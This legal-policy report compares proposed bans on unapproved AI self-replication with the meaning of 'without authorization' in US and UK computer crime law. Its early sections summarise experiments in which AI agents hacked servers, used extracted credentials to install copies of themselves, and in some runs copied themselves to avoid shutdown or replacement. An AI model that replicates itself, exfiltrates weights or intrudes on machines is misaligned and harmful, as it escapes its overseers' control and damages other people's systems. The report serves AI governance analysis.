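# "Without authorization" in computer crime law as a model for bans on AI self-replication

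## Approval clauses for AI copying and the computer laws they resemble

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would forbid an AI system to copy itself without human approval. This report calls such a rule an approval clause. Companies start and stop copies of their AI systems all day, so the rule would leave most copying alone and prohibit only copying that nobody approved. Computer crime laws take the same form. American law since the 1980s, and British law since 1990, has made it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and courts have been working out ever since what authorization is, who can give it and what happens when it expires. Anyone who drafts an approval clause faces the same questions, with the added difficulty that software may be doing the copying.

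### The wording of the clauses

The best-known approval clause comes from the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing in March 2024 (IDAIS-Beijing). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended, according to the hosts' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Participants agreed on five "red lines", limits that no AI system should cross. The first, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so a system could not avoid the limit by slightly altering its copies.

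Read literally, the last two words, "and assistance", mean that a system with full approval still violates the clause if it can copy itself unaided. That probably wasn't the intent, but the statement doesn't define "assistance" or "approval", or specify which human has to approve.

The second clause comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 with the backing of more than 300 prominent figures. The campaign wants governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but endorses no particular one. Its 2026 list of examples includes a ban on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits this to the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but its version replaces "approval" with "authorization", drops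 the reference to assistance, and shifts the prohibition to the people who develop and deploy the system. Elsewhere on the same page, the campaign paraphrases the Beijing line as a restriction on replication "without human oversight". That is a third standard, because a person can oversee copying that they never approved.

Both of these clauses restrict what a system is *able* to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, which Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's expert councils wrote in March 2025, includes a rule about conduct: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Someone breaches a conduct clause when a forbidden copy is made, but breaches an ability clause earlier, by building a system that could make one, even if it never does. Under a conduct clause, an investigator asks afterwards whether anyone approved a particular copy, whereas an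 ability clause requires the system to be unable to copy itself until a human approves.

Commentators switch between the two kinds without saying so. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues restate the Beijing clause as a prohibition on the act of self-replicating without approval, while the hosts' announcement restates it as a ban on developing systems that "can autonomously replicate" and doesn't mention approval. Zeng and colleagues also complain that the Beijing lines look somewhat ad hoc and lack an underlying theory. The World Economic Forum piece is also inconsistent. Its introduction refers to "unauthorized self-replication" and its list to copies made "autonomously", which is different because a cloud service that adds copies on a schedule acts autonomously and with authorization.

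American bills of 2025 and 2026 come close to this wording but do not adopt it. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was later revised, lists "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" among the "critical safety incidents" that a large developer must be ready to identify and handle. This would presumably cover an AI system that exfiltrated its own weights from the developer's servers, as well as a human who stole them. However, the category is for reporting and preparedness and does not ban copying. The bill defines "model weight" and "property" but not "unauthorized", the word that determines what the category covers, a gap Congress also left in its computer crime statute forty years ago.

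Two other bills leave permission out. S. 2938, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would have the government test for "self-replication capabilities" and report them to Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar summarised in September 2026, would outlaw any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. Their summary does not mention replication, but it illustrates a ban based purely on ability, under which approval from a user or owner would not make a prohibited system legal.

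### What copying an AI system involves

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model ordinarily cannot read its own weights, and so cannot copy itself the way a program copies a file. Once someone connects the model to tools, it can act as an agent, meaning that a surrounding program turns its output into actions, such as typing commands into a console. If the console can reach the disk where the weights are stored, the agent can copy the file and start a new instance.

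The weights do nothing by themselves. A working copy also needs a machine with enough memory, a program that runs the weights and, usually, a "harness" that feeds the model its instructions and carries out the commands it writes. If the machine belongs to somebody else, the copy also needs credentials, such as a password, or some other way in. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counted a replication as successful only when the new copy answered requests, which requires all of these.

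Their experiments also show that it can be unclear what counts as an AI copying "itself". Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so the researchers had them install the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable Chinese model, instead. Under the Beijing wording, this may count as self-replication if Qwen is considered a system "of similar or greater abilities". In some other runs, without being prompted, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of sending them from its own machine, which produced another working copy even though the agent had copied nothing from itself.

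Most copying is routine. One running copy of a model can answer only so many requests at a time, so a provider with many customers runs many identical copies. Scaling software starts more when the queue grows and shuts them down when it shrinks, without anyone approving each one. Routine scaling is close enough to dangerous self-replication that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested for the latter by asking agents to keep the load on a service balanced and watching whether they replicated themselves to do it. A later version of the test added an automated process that kept shutting services down to reclaim resources. Agents now also run in large numbers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in a single safety exercise that went wrong.

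### What tests of self-replication have found

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first widely noticed results in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They reported that two language models copied themselves in more than half of the trials, and described cases in which a model used copying to avoid shutdown or to start a chain of replicas. In March 2025, a follow-up by Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves. Some of these had 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), small enough for a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had rated the same risk as minimal for their own models.

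The title of the 2024 paper makes sense only if the red line concerns ability. The systems could copy themselves, which is enough to breach an ability clause. Under a conduct clause, the finding looks much weaker, because the copying took place in an experiment that people had set up to observe it.

RepliBench, a British test suite, gave more cautious results in 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. Across 86 tasks, five leading models succeeded on many components but posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed more than half of the tasks in 15 of 20 task families when given ten attempts at each task. But RepliBench scored the parts separately, and the Fudan experiments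 gave the agent access to the target machine from the start, so neither showed a model breaking into a computer and then copying itself there.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, showed this in May 2026. They told an agent to attack a server running a deliberately vulnerable web application, extract the login credentials and install a full copy of the model. The freely downloadable Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Among Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. These percentages exclude refusals, which were common for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs without refusals, or about 15% if refusals count as failures. Hacking the server was often easier than installing the copy. A larger Qwen model gained full control of the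 target in 64% of its runs, but in most of those the helper agent it launched failed even to find the model files.

One of their experiments bears directly on approval. The researchers gave a single prompt to an agent on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and passed the prompt on. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first prompt. A human plainly asked for the first copy, but it is less clear whether anyone gave "explicit" approval for the third, and none of the clauses settles the question.

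The newest major test concerns small models on cheap hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) gives the details. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly. In a simulated network of eight machines, GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, reached every machine in four of five trials. When small models left notes for their successors, their success rate at the setup step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models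 would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. A replicator built on small models would be slow, doubling in days, and hard to eliminate because it would have no central off switch.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the test software launched the programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are fair points against the idea that such a worm is about to appear in people's homes. They are weaker objections to the narrower finding that a model can carry out the copying when somebody wants it to. Palisade's agents did have to break in, though they only had to exploit a single easy flaw and faced no other defences.

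There is less evidence on whether models copy themselves without being asked. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models attempted self-replication when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The trade publication MeriTalk lists cases outside the laboratory from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These were intrusions, and the reports do not describe a model copying its weights out.

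An approval clause based on a model's ability to copy itself would already prohibit models that anyone can download, and no later approval process could restrict access to them. A clause based on conduct would apply mainly to future conduct. Company policy offers little support for either clause. The Global Call cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks as examples of red lines already in operation, but Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

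### The computer crime statutes and the parts of an offence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main American federal law against hacking. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information. Congress never defined "without authorization". It defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the user is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Supreme Court interpreted that definition in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. The statute covers practically every computer connected to the internet. It also lets victims sue for damages, which is why lawsuits between companies have shaped much of its meaning.

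The United Kingdom's similar law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA). Parliament passed it after the House of Lords ruled in 1988 that forgery law did not cover two men who had used other people's passwords to enter British Telecom's Prestel information service. Under section 1, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Unlike Congress, Parliament defined lack of authorization, by reference to the consent of a person entitled to give it.

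To convict someone of an offence like these, the prosecution must prove three elements: an act, here gaining access to a computer; the absence of permission; and the required intent or knowledge. In many crimes the act is plainly wrong in itself, but millions of people log in to computers every morning. The main difference between the criminal and the employee is permission, so if it is unclear what counts as permission, it is also unclear who has committed the crime.

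Approval clauses for AI copying are structured like laws against accessing a computer "without authorization." Starting another copy of a model is as ordinary as logging in, and these clauses prohibit it only when done without approval.

| Rule | Act or state of affairs | Missing permission | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, broadest offence | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | "Without authorization", or beyond it | Intention |
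| CMA, section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function so as to reach a program or data | Consent of a person entitled to give it | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that the access is unauthorized |
| IDAIS | A system's ability to copy or improve itself | "Explicit human approval and assistance" | None stated |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Developing or deploying a system capable of replicating | "Explicit human authorization" | None stated |
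| World Economic Forum | A system's making copies of itself | None stated, unless "autonomously" implies it | None stated |

The obvious gap is in the last column. It is understandable, since the clauses were written as principles for diplomats, not as statutes. But a legislature that turned one into a crime would have to decide whose knowledge matters and what that person must have known. The World Economic Forum piece suggests one solution, which is to treat a rule about AI behaviour mainly as a design requirement that developers meet in advance, and to keep after-the-fact penalties mainly for human misuse.

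### Seven test cases

A definition of approval that sounds fine in the abstract can give strange results on particular facts. Each hypothetical case below tests a different part of the wording.

- LOAD: A cloud service starts 400 extra copies of a model when demand rises, under a setting that someone chose months earlier.
- PRIVATE USE: An engineer whose employer allows her to start copies for testing starts them for her own private business.
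- FOUND PASSWORD: An agent copies itself to another company's server, using a working password that it found.
- OVERNIGHT TASK: Told to finish a job by morning, an agent starts 20 copies of itself on servers that its user rents.
- WITHDRAWN APPROVAL: A person who approved copying withdraws the approval while 50 copies are running, and the copies go on copying.
- WILLING OWNER: The owner of a group of machines approves unlimited copying on them.
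- LABORATORY TEST: Researchers check whether a model can copy itself.

FOUND PASSWORD is the most realistic of these. Palisade's agents accessed their targets with login details they had extracted. According to FindLaw, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

Every experiment above was a laboratory test, the one case for which American drafters have already begun to write exceptions. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the same month that would give the government emergency powers over dangerous systems, excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave.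 The Hugging Face intrusion began in such a test, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that an identical event would therefore not appear to trigger the new powers.

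## Breaking a rule or passing a barrier: the American dispute

Of the seven cases, American judges would find PRIVATE USE the most familiar. The engineer has permission to start copies, but her employer gave it for testing and she uses it for her own business. If she had opened a customer database instead, her case would look like many that federal courts have heard under the CFAA. For about twenty years, judges disagreed over whether a person who breaks the conditions of her access loses her authorization. The Supreme Court answered part of the question in 2021 and expressly left the rest open.

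### The words of the statute

The CFAA's broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), has two key phrases, "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access", and the Act defines only the second. Under section 1030(e)(6), a person "exceeds authorized access" if he enters a computer "with authorization" and then gets or changes information that he "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". This definition is of limited help because it depends on the words "authorization" and "entitled", neither of which Congress defined.

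The line between the two phrases was blurry in practice, although they seem to separate outsiders from insiders. A stranger who guesses a password has no authorization, while a payroll clerk who gets into the chief executive's files has exceeded hers. Orin Kerr, a law professor who has long argued for a narrow reading of the statute, recalls in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that the government often merged the two phrases into "unauthorized access" in its briefs, and that nobody really knew what made access unauthorized.

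Courts have to give "without authorization" the same meaning in a lawsuit for damages as in a prosecution. Many of the rulings came from employers suing former employees, so a judge who read the phrase broadly to help an employer would also have expanded the crime.

### Three readings and five cases

On the barrier reading, access is unauthorized only if the person gets past a technical control, such as a password check. On the rule reading, breaking a contract or workplace policy is enough, as is using the access for something other than its stated purpose. Some courts also used a loyalty reading, taken from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. On this reading, an employee has authority only while she is acting for her employer, so she loses it when she turns against the employer, even if nobody has told her she has lost it.

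The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, applied the loyalty reading in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* in 2006. Jacob Citrin found properties for a real estate business, which had lent him a laptop. He decided to quit and start his own business, and before returning the laptop he ran a program that permanently erased its files, including evidence of his own misconduct. His employer sued under a part of the CFAA that covers damage to data. Citrin had been free to use the laptop, and his contract even let him "return or destroy" data when he left, but the court let the suit go ahead. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that Citrin's disloyalty had ended his agency and, with it, his authority to use the laptop. Posner also doubted that the employer had ever meant to let him destroy files it had no other copy of.

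The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, refused to follow this in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). Christopher Brekka worked for an addiction treatment centre and emailed some of its documents to himself and his wife. The centre had no rule against this, but argued that Brekka had lost his authorization by acting in his own interest. The court held that an employee has authorization when the employer gives him permission to use the computer, whatever his motives. Otherwise, a change in his motives could make his computer use a crime without warning.

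Two criminal appeals in 2010 tested the rule reading, which Brekka's case had not done because his employer had no relevant policy. Dimetriace John, an account manager at Citigroup, passed customers' account details to her half-brother, who used them for fraud. She needed access to such accounts for her job, but Citigroup's policies forbade misusing that access. In *United States v. John*, the Fifth Circuit upheld her computer crime convictions, reasoning that authorization can be limited by purpose, at least when the user knows or should know that she is furthering a crime. The Eleventh Circuit went further in *United States v. Rodriguez*. Roberto Rodriguez answered calls for the Social Security Administration, which allowed employees to look up records only for business, and he looked up 17 people for personal reasons. Nobody accused him of using the records for fraud, but the court upheld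 his conviction because he had broken the agency's rule.

The Ninth Circuit faced the rule reading in *United States v. Nosal*. David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and got former colleagues to download contact details from its confidential database for a competing business. The colleagues had valid logins, but company policy forbade them to disclose the data. In 2011 a divided panel of three judges allowed the charges. The majority relied partly on *Brekka*, reasoning that an employer who decides who has permission can also decide on what terms. In 2012 a larger panel of the court disagreed, holding that "exceeds authorized access" covers breaches of restrictions on access to information, not on its use. The judges worried that people would lack fair warning, since company policies are often "lengthy, opaque, subject to change and seldom read".

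Applying each reading to all five cases shows how far apart they are.

| Case | Conduct | Barrier reading | Rule reading | Loyalty reading | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Citrin* (2006) | Erased the employer's files before leaving | Authorized | Unclear, given the "return or destroy" clause | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| *Brekka* (2009) | Emailed the employer's documents to himself | Authorized | Authorized, as no rule forbade it | Unauthorized, if he was acting against the employer | Authorized |
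| *John* (2010) | Passed on customer data for fraud | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| *Rodriguez* (2010) | Looked up 17 people for personal reasons | Authorized | Unauthorized | Probably unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| *Nosal* (2012) | Had colleagues download data for a rival business | Authorized | Unauthorized | Unauthorized | Authorized |

Under the barrier reading, none of the five defendants committed this offence, although juries had convicted two of them. Each had a working login or the employer's laptop, or relied on people who did.

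These disagreements mattered because each federal court of appeals sets the law for the trial courts in its own group of states. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) lists the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits as taking a broad view, under which a forbidden purpose could make access unlawful. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits took a narrow view, reasoning that Congress had meant to punish hacking. A bank employee who misused customer records could therefore commit a federal computer crime in Texas but not in California.

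Not all of the narrow courts had adopted the barrier reading, however. *Nosal* excluded rules about the *use* of information but left some room for a written rule about *access*, such as a policy that nobody outside the finance team may open the payroll folder. The distinction came up again in the Supreme Court nine years later.

### *Van Buren v. United States*

Nathan Van Buren was a police sergeant in Georgia with a valid login to a law enforcement database of licence plates. Department policy allowed him to search it only for police work. In a sting operation, he took money to look up a plate for a man who wanted to track down a woman. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the Eleventh Circuit, which had decided *Rodriguez*, upheld the conviction.

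In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Van Buren by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depends heavily on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that a person is entitled "so" to obtain information only if he has a right to obtain it in the particular circumstances. On that reading, Van Buren had exceeded his access, because he had a right to look up plates for police work but not for a bribe. Van Buren argued that "so" must refer to something already mentioned in the definition, and that the only manner of obtaining information mentioned there is through a computer one is authorized to access. On his reading, if he could get plate records through the police computer at all, he was entitled "so" to obtain them.

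Barrett agreed with Van Buren. Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that Barrett objected to the government's reading because it would bring in limits from anywhere, including private agreements, when the definition refers to none. That reading also had the odd result that an employee could lawfully open a file in "Folder Y" in the morning and commit a crime by opening the same file in the afternoon for a forbidden purpose.

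The government replied that Van Buren's reading made the word "so" redundant. Barrett answered with the example of someone who may read certain files on paper but not on the computer. Without "so", that person could open them on the computer and argue that she was entitled to the information anyway. The word rules out that argument because it means that only a right to obtain the information by computer counts.

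The structure of the offence supported the same conclusion. The government argued that a person's purpose mattered only under "exceeds authorized access", not under "without authorization". Barrett noted that it could not explain why Congress would forbid obtaining information for an improper purpose but allow using the computer itself for one. She treated both phrases alike, as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter particular areas within it. Van Buren could enter the database, so the gate was up. He would have exceeded his access if he had taken records from a folder that was off limits to him.

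Barrett also warned that the government's reading would attach criminal penalties to "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Many employers restrict their computers to business use, so an employee who read the news on a work computer would commit a federal crime. Someone who broke a website's terms by embellishing a dating profile or using a false name on Facebook might also commit one. Prosecutors had tried a similar theory against a MySpace user in *United States v. Drew*. But Barrett presented these consequences as extra support for a conclusion she had already drawn from the text.

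Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. Thomas focused on the word "entitled". He argued that being entitled means having a right, and that whether someone has that right depends on the circumstances. A person allowed to enter land for one purpose trespasses if he uses that entry for another, and Thomas thought the same should hold for computers.

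This is closer to how people ordinarily talk about permission. A neighbour given a key to water the plants does not have permission to throw a party, even though the key works. The majority's approach also leaves out insiders who misuse records they are allowed to open, a problem Alito raised at the hearing with the example of a bank employee in fraud detection. As the Congressional Research Service points out, an employee who is allowed to open business records for billing does not violate the CFAA by opening them to sell to a competitor or a foreign government. Other laws may still apply, such as those on trade secrets, espionage and wire fraud.

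### Footnotes 8 and 9

The gates test replaces the problem of defining "authorization" with that of defining "gate". A password prompt is clearly a gate. It is less clear whether a sentence in the staff handbook is, and two consecutive footnotes in the opinion support different answers.

In footnote 9, Barrett drew support from a neighbouring provision that bans trafficking in passwords. She wrote that this provision concerns authentication, which depends on whether a user's credentials let him through "a computer's access gate" and not on other limits on the scope of his access. If that is the test for the whole statute, written policies don't matter. But in footnote 8 the Court said it "need not address" whether the test depends only on technological limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies".

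In footnote 8, the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide what can count as a gate. Footnote 9 adds an argument for the majority's interpretation, but a later judge can find that argument persuasive and still rule, without contradicting the Court, that some policies count as gates. The digital rights group EFF, which wanted a purely technical test, therefore concluded that the Court had neither adopted nor rejected one.

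Kerr had urged a technical test in a brief that the Court cited in footnote 8. He was puzzled at first that the Court left open whether policies matter at all, because it had rejected the government's argument that a workplace policy limited Van Buren's authorization.

The Congressional Research Service offers one way to reconcile them, by separating rules about purpose from rules about areas. An employee who plays solitaire on a computer meant for business breaks a rule about purpose, which is not a crime under *Van Buren*. If the policy instead forbids anyone to open the games folder, she has entered a forbidden area and might commit a crime even though the folder has no password. But the Service also notes that much of the opinion weighs against this reading, because the Court repeatedly describes the offence as a kind of hacking.

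A further, practical objection is that an employer can easily rewrite a rule about purpose as a rule about which areas employees may enter. "Use the database for police work only" becomes "the database is off limits to anyone without an open case". If the second version counted as a closed gate, *Van Buren* would protect employees only from employers who had not reworded their rules, and the everyday conduct that worried Barrett could become criminal again.

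Written terms could play a smaller role in two other ways. Courts could apply a mostly technical test and use the terms to help interpret a technical barrier. For example, a password normally keeps people out, but it restricts them much less if the owner shares it and has a policy of letting them use it. Alternatively, an owner could withdraw permission altogether by sending a particular person a letter telling them to stay away, as the Ninth Circuit had allowed in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*.

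Kerr's own solution starts from trespass. A court must distinguish real barriers from "speed bumps", which slow people down without marking a place as private, and the difference depends partly on what people generally understand a given control to mean. Kerr prefers authentication as the test. This version of the barrier reading is workable, but a court still has to decide which technical measures are serious enough to count.

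### *hiQ v. LinkedIn* and *NRA Group v. Durenleau*

After the ruling, the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* said it was still uncertain whether letters or terms of service could close a gate, but expected courts to read the gate metaphor narrowly. They mostly have, with some resistance. In 2021, for example, a federal trial court in Utah wrote that *Van Buren* does not make hacking a password the only way to obtain access without authorization.

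In the first major appeal, hiQ, a data analytics company, had used automated software to collect, or "scrape", profiles that LinkedIn members had made visible to anyone. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited scraping, and LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019, reconsidered on the Supreme Court's instructions after *Van Buren*, and reached the same result in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022).

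The court sorted computers into three kinds, which Mondaq's *Data Scraping in hiQ v. LinkedIn* quotes in full. Some are open to the general public and require no permission, some require authorization that the person has, and some require authorization that the person lacks, either for the whole computer or for the part she enters. The gates are up in the second case and down in the third. A public web page has no gates, so LinkedIn's letter could not make hiQ's access unauthorized.

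LinkedIn used software to detect and slow down automated visitors, and it blocked about 95 million automated attempts to collect data every day, but the court still treated the public profiles as open. On this approach, a technical obstacle counts as a gate only if visitors in general need permission to enter, as they do when a site asks for a username and password. *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the opinion does not list what else would qualify, and suggests that a puzzle for screening out bots probably would not.

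*hiQ* is weaker authority than it may appear, because the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. It had to find only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about the CFAA. LinkedIn later won on its contract claims under its user agreement, which the narrow reading of the criminal statute had left enforceable.

Model weights that anyone can download would fall into hiQ's open category. On the barrier reading, an AI system would not need permission to copy them from a public website, because it would pass no gate. An approval clause, by contrast, requires approval for all copying by the system, even from a public source.

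The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, addressed footnote 8 directly in 2025. The losing employer was NRA Group, a debt-collection firm, whose *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) to the Supreme Court includes the amended opinion as an appendix. NRA forbade employees to share passwords or store them in readable form. Employees could enter its systems only from the office or through a company laptop with a secure connection.

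In January 2021 Nicole Durenleau, a compliance manager, was at home with COVID and had no company laptop. Her supervisor found a letter on her desk about an expired state licence. The firm had until the end of that day to pay a $250 fine and renew it, and the chief executive emailed Durenleau that how she did it was her problem. Durenleau shared her own login with a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, by phone. Badaczewski logged in as Durenleau, opened a spreadsheet called "My Passwords.xlsx" and gave her the login for the licensing system. The next day Badaczewski logged in again and emailed the whole spreadsheet to Durenleau's personal account, apparently by mistake. Both women said they had been sexually harassed at the firm. After they left, the firm, NRA, sued them under the CFAA and several other laws.

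The court ruled for the women. It held that an employer cannot sue current employees under the CFAA for breaking workplace computer policies without evidence of "code-based hacking". Judge Thomas Ambro wrote that the gates were up, even if NRA's policies were road signs telling the women to turn around. The court pointed out that people can be prosecuted under the same words, and suggested that employers sue for breach of contract or fraud instead.

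The ruling is very clear on policies, but its treatment of the technical controls is less convincing. NRA's firewalls blocked Durenleau's access from home, and Badaczewski logged in to Durenleau's account with Durenleau's password. The court answered that both women were employees with access to NRA's systems, and that Badaczewski had Durenleau's credentials and her consent. But the test in *Van Buren* applies to particular areas within a computer as well as the computer as a whole, and Badaczewski's own login presumably did not open Durenleau's files. NRA Group quoted a passage from *Nosal* suggesting that an employee who logs in as someone else obtains information in a manner she is not authorized to use.

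The court's second argument is probably safer. The court reasoned that even if Badaczewski had exceeded her access, she had not done so intentionally, because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. Neither argument would help much in FOUND PASSWORD, where no account holder gave consent and the agent has no existing access to the other company's server.

The court also adopted a definition from earlier cases, under which an employee is authorized to access a computer when the employer "approves or sanctions his admission" to it. That definition depends on human approval and does not mention passwords. But the court treated NRA as having given this approval when it hired the two women, and did not read the company's policies as limiting it. An employer can still end approval completely by saying so. The court distinguished an earlier case in which a contractor acted without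 authorization because he logged on after the client firm had dismissed him and told him to stay away.

The Third Circuit's *Sur Petition for Rehearing* (2025) records that the October opinion replaced one from August without changing the result. NRA then asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that the ruling left employers without protection under the CFAA, however good their policies were. In January 2026, Justice Alito refused to suspend the judgment, according to SCOTUSblog's *NRA Group, LLC v. Durenleau*, and NRA filed a full petition for review. Refusing to suspend a judgment does not endorse the lower court's reasoning.

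The Ninth Circuit returned to the statute in August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about an AI agent. The court decided the case on the question of who had accessed Amazon's computers (Jones Day, *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, 2026), so the ruling does not establish that a written policy can make access unauthorized.

### The engineer's private copies

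Suppose a statute made it a crime to copy an AI system without human approval but did not define approval. In PRIVATE USE, a prosecutor would rely on the rule reading and argue that nobody approved the copies, because the employer approved copies for testing and these were for something else. The engineer's lawyer would rely on the barrier reading and argue that the employer gave the engineer an account that can start copies, that she used it to start these, and that her purpose is a matter between her and the employer.

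*Van Buren* supports the engineer, who is in nearly the same position as the sergeant, with valid credentials and an improper purpose. The loyalty reading would be the harshest, because her authority would end as soon as she began working against her employer's interests. Even test copies she started later the same day might then be unapproved.

Small changes in the facts can alter the result. The table treats approval to copy as courts have treated authorization to access a computer.

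| What the employer did | Barrier reading | Rule reading | Likely result after *Van Buren* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told her to start copies only for testing | Approved | Unapproved | Approved |
| Told her never to use the commercial servers, but did not block her account | Approved | Unapproved | Open under footnote 8; approved if a court follows *Durenleau* |
| Blocked her account from the commercial servers, and she broke through | Unapproved | Unapproved | Unapproved |

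The middle row matters most for AI copying. Someone who approves replication would probably want to limit the number of copies, the machines they run on and the date by which they must stop. These limits concern scope more than purpose, and footnote 8 leaves their legal effect uncertain unless software also enforces them.

The same difficulty arises when the approved copier is an agent. An operator might give an agent an account that can start any number of copies, and tell it in written instructions to start no more than 20. On the barrier reading, those instructions are equivalent to a staff handbook. A twenty-first copy would breach them but still count as approved, because the account allowed it. An agent that found an unprotected machine could also copy itself there without passing any barrier, so the clause's effect would depend on how well other people had secured their computers.

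The rule reading avoids this result, but it would also cover people whom nobody wants to prosecute. If the user in OVERNIGHT TASK had agreed, without reading them, to a cloud provider's terms that limited him to ten copies, his agent's eleventh copy would be unapproved and he might be a criminal. Judges in *Nosal*, *Van Buren* and *Durenleau* all had people like him in mind.

The American record therefore suggests that if a statute leaves "approval" undefined, courts will have to decide whether copying in breach of a condition is copying without approval, and that they will tend to decide it isn't if the statute is criminal. The rule of lenity supports that reading, and so does the concern that private companies would otherwise write the criminal law through their policies.

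It is only a tendency. Four courts of appeals had taken the broad view before 2021, and three Supreme Court justices still did. Barrett's main argument also depended on the word "so", which no approval clause contains. Her argument about commonplace activity would apply better to these clauses, though it would be weaker against a law that covered only a few large developers. The Beijing clause might even favour the prosecutor, because it requires "explicit" approval and a judge could reasonably say that nobody explicitly approved copies for the engineer's private business.

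The prediction is weaker still for a treaty or a licensing scheme with no criminal penalties. Courts read the CFAA narrowly in civil cases partly because the same words also define a crime. A regulator enforcing a licence that allows "up to 400 copies, for testing" would not have that reason to read its terms narrowly, and could treat the 401st copy as a breach.

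## Consent from the person entitled to give it: the British definition

Parliament defined unauthorized access by consent and did not mention passwords or other barriers. This makes the CMA a better model than the American statute for approval clauses, which also depend on whether somebody agreed. But a court still has to decide who was entitled to agree and what they agreed to, and British judges have found both questions difficult.

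### Two definitions of "unauthorized"

The basic offence, in section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, requires that a person intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The person doesn't have to succeed. Ormerod and Laird (2021) note in *Computer misuse offences* that switching the computer on with that intent and knowledge is enough.

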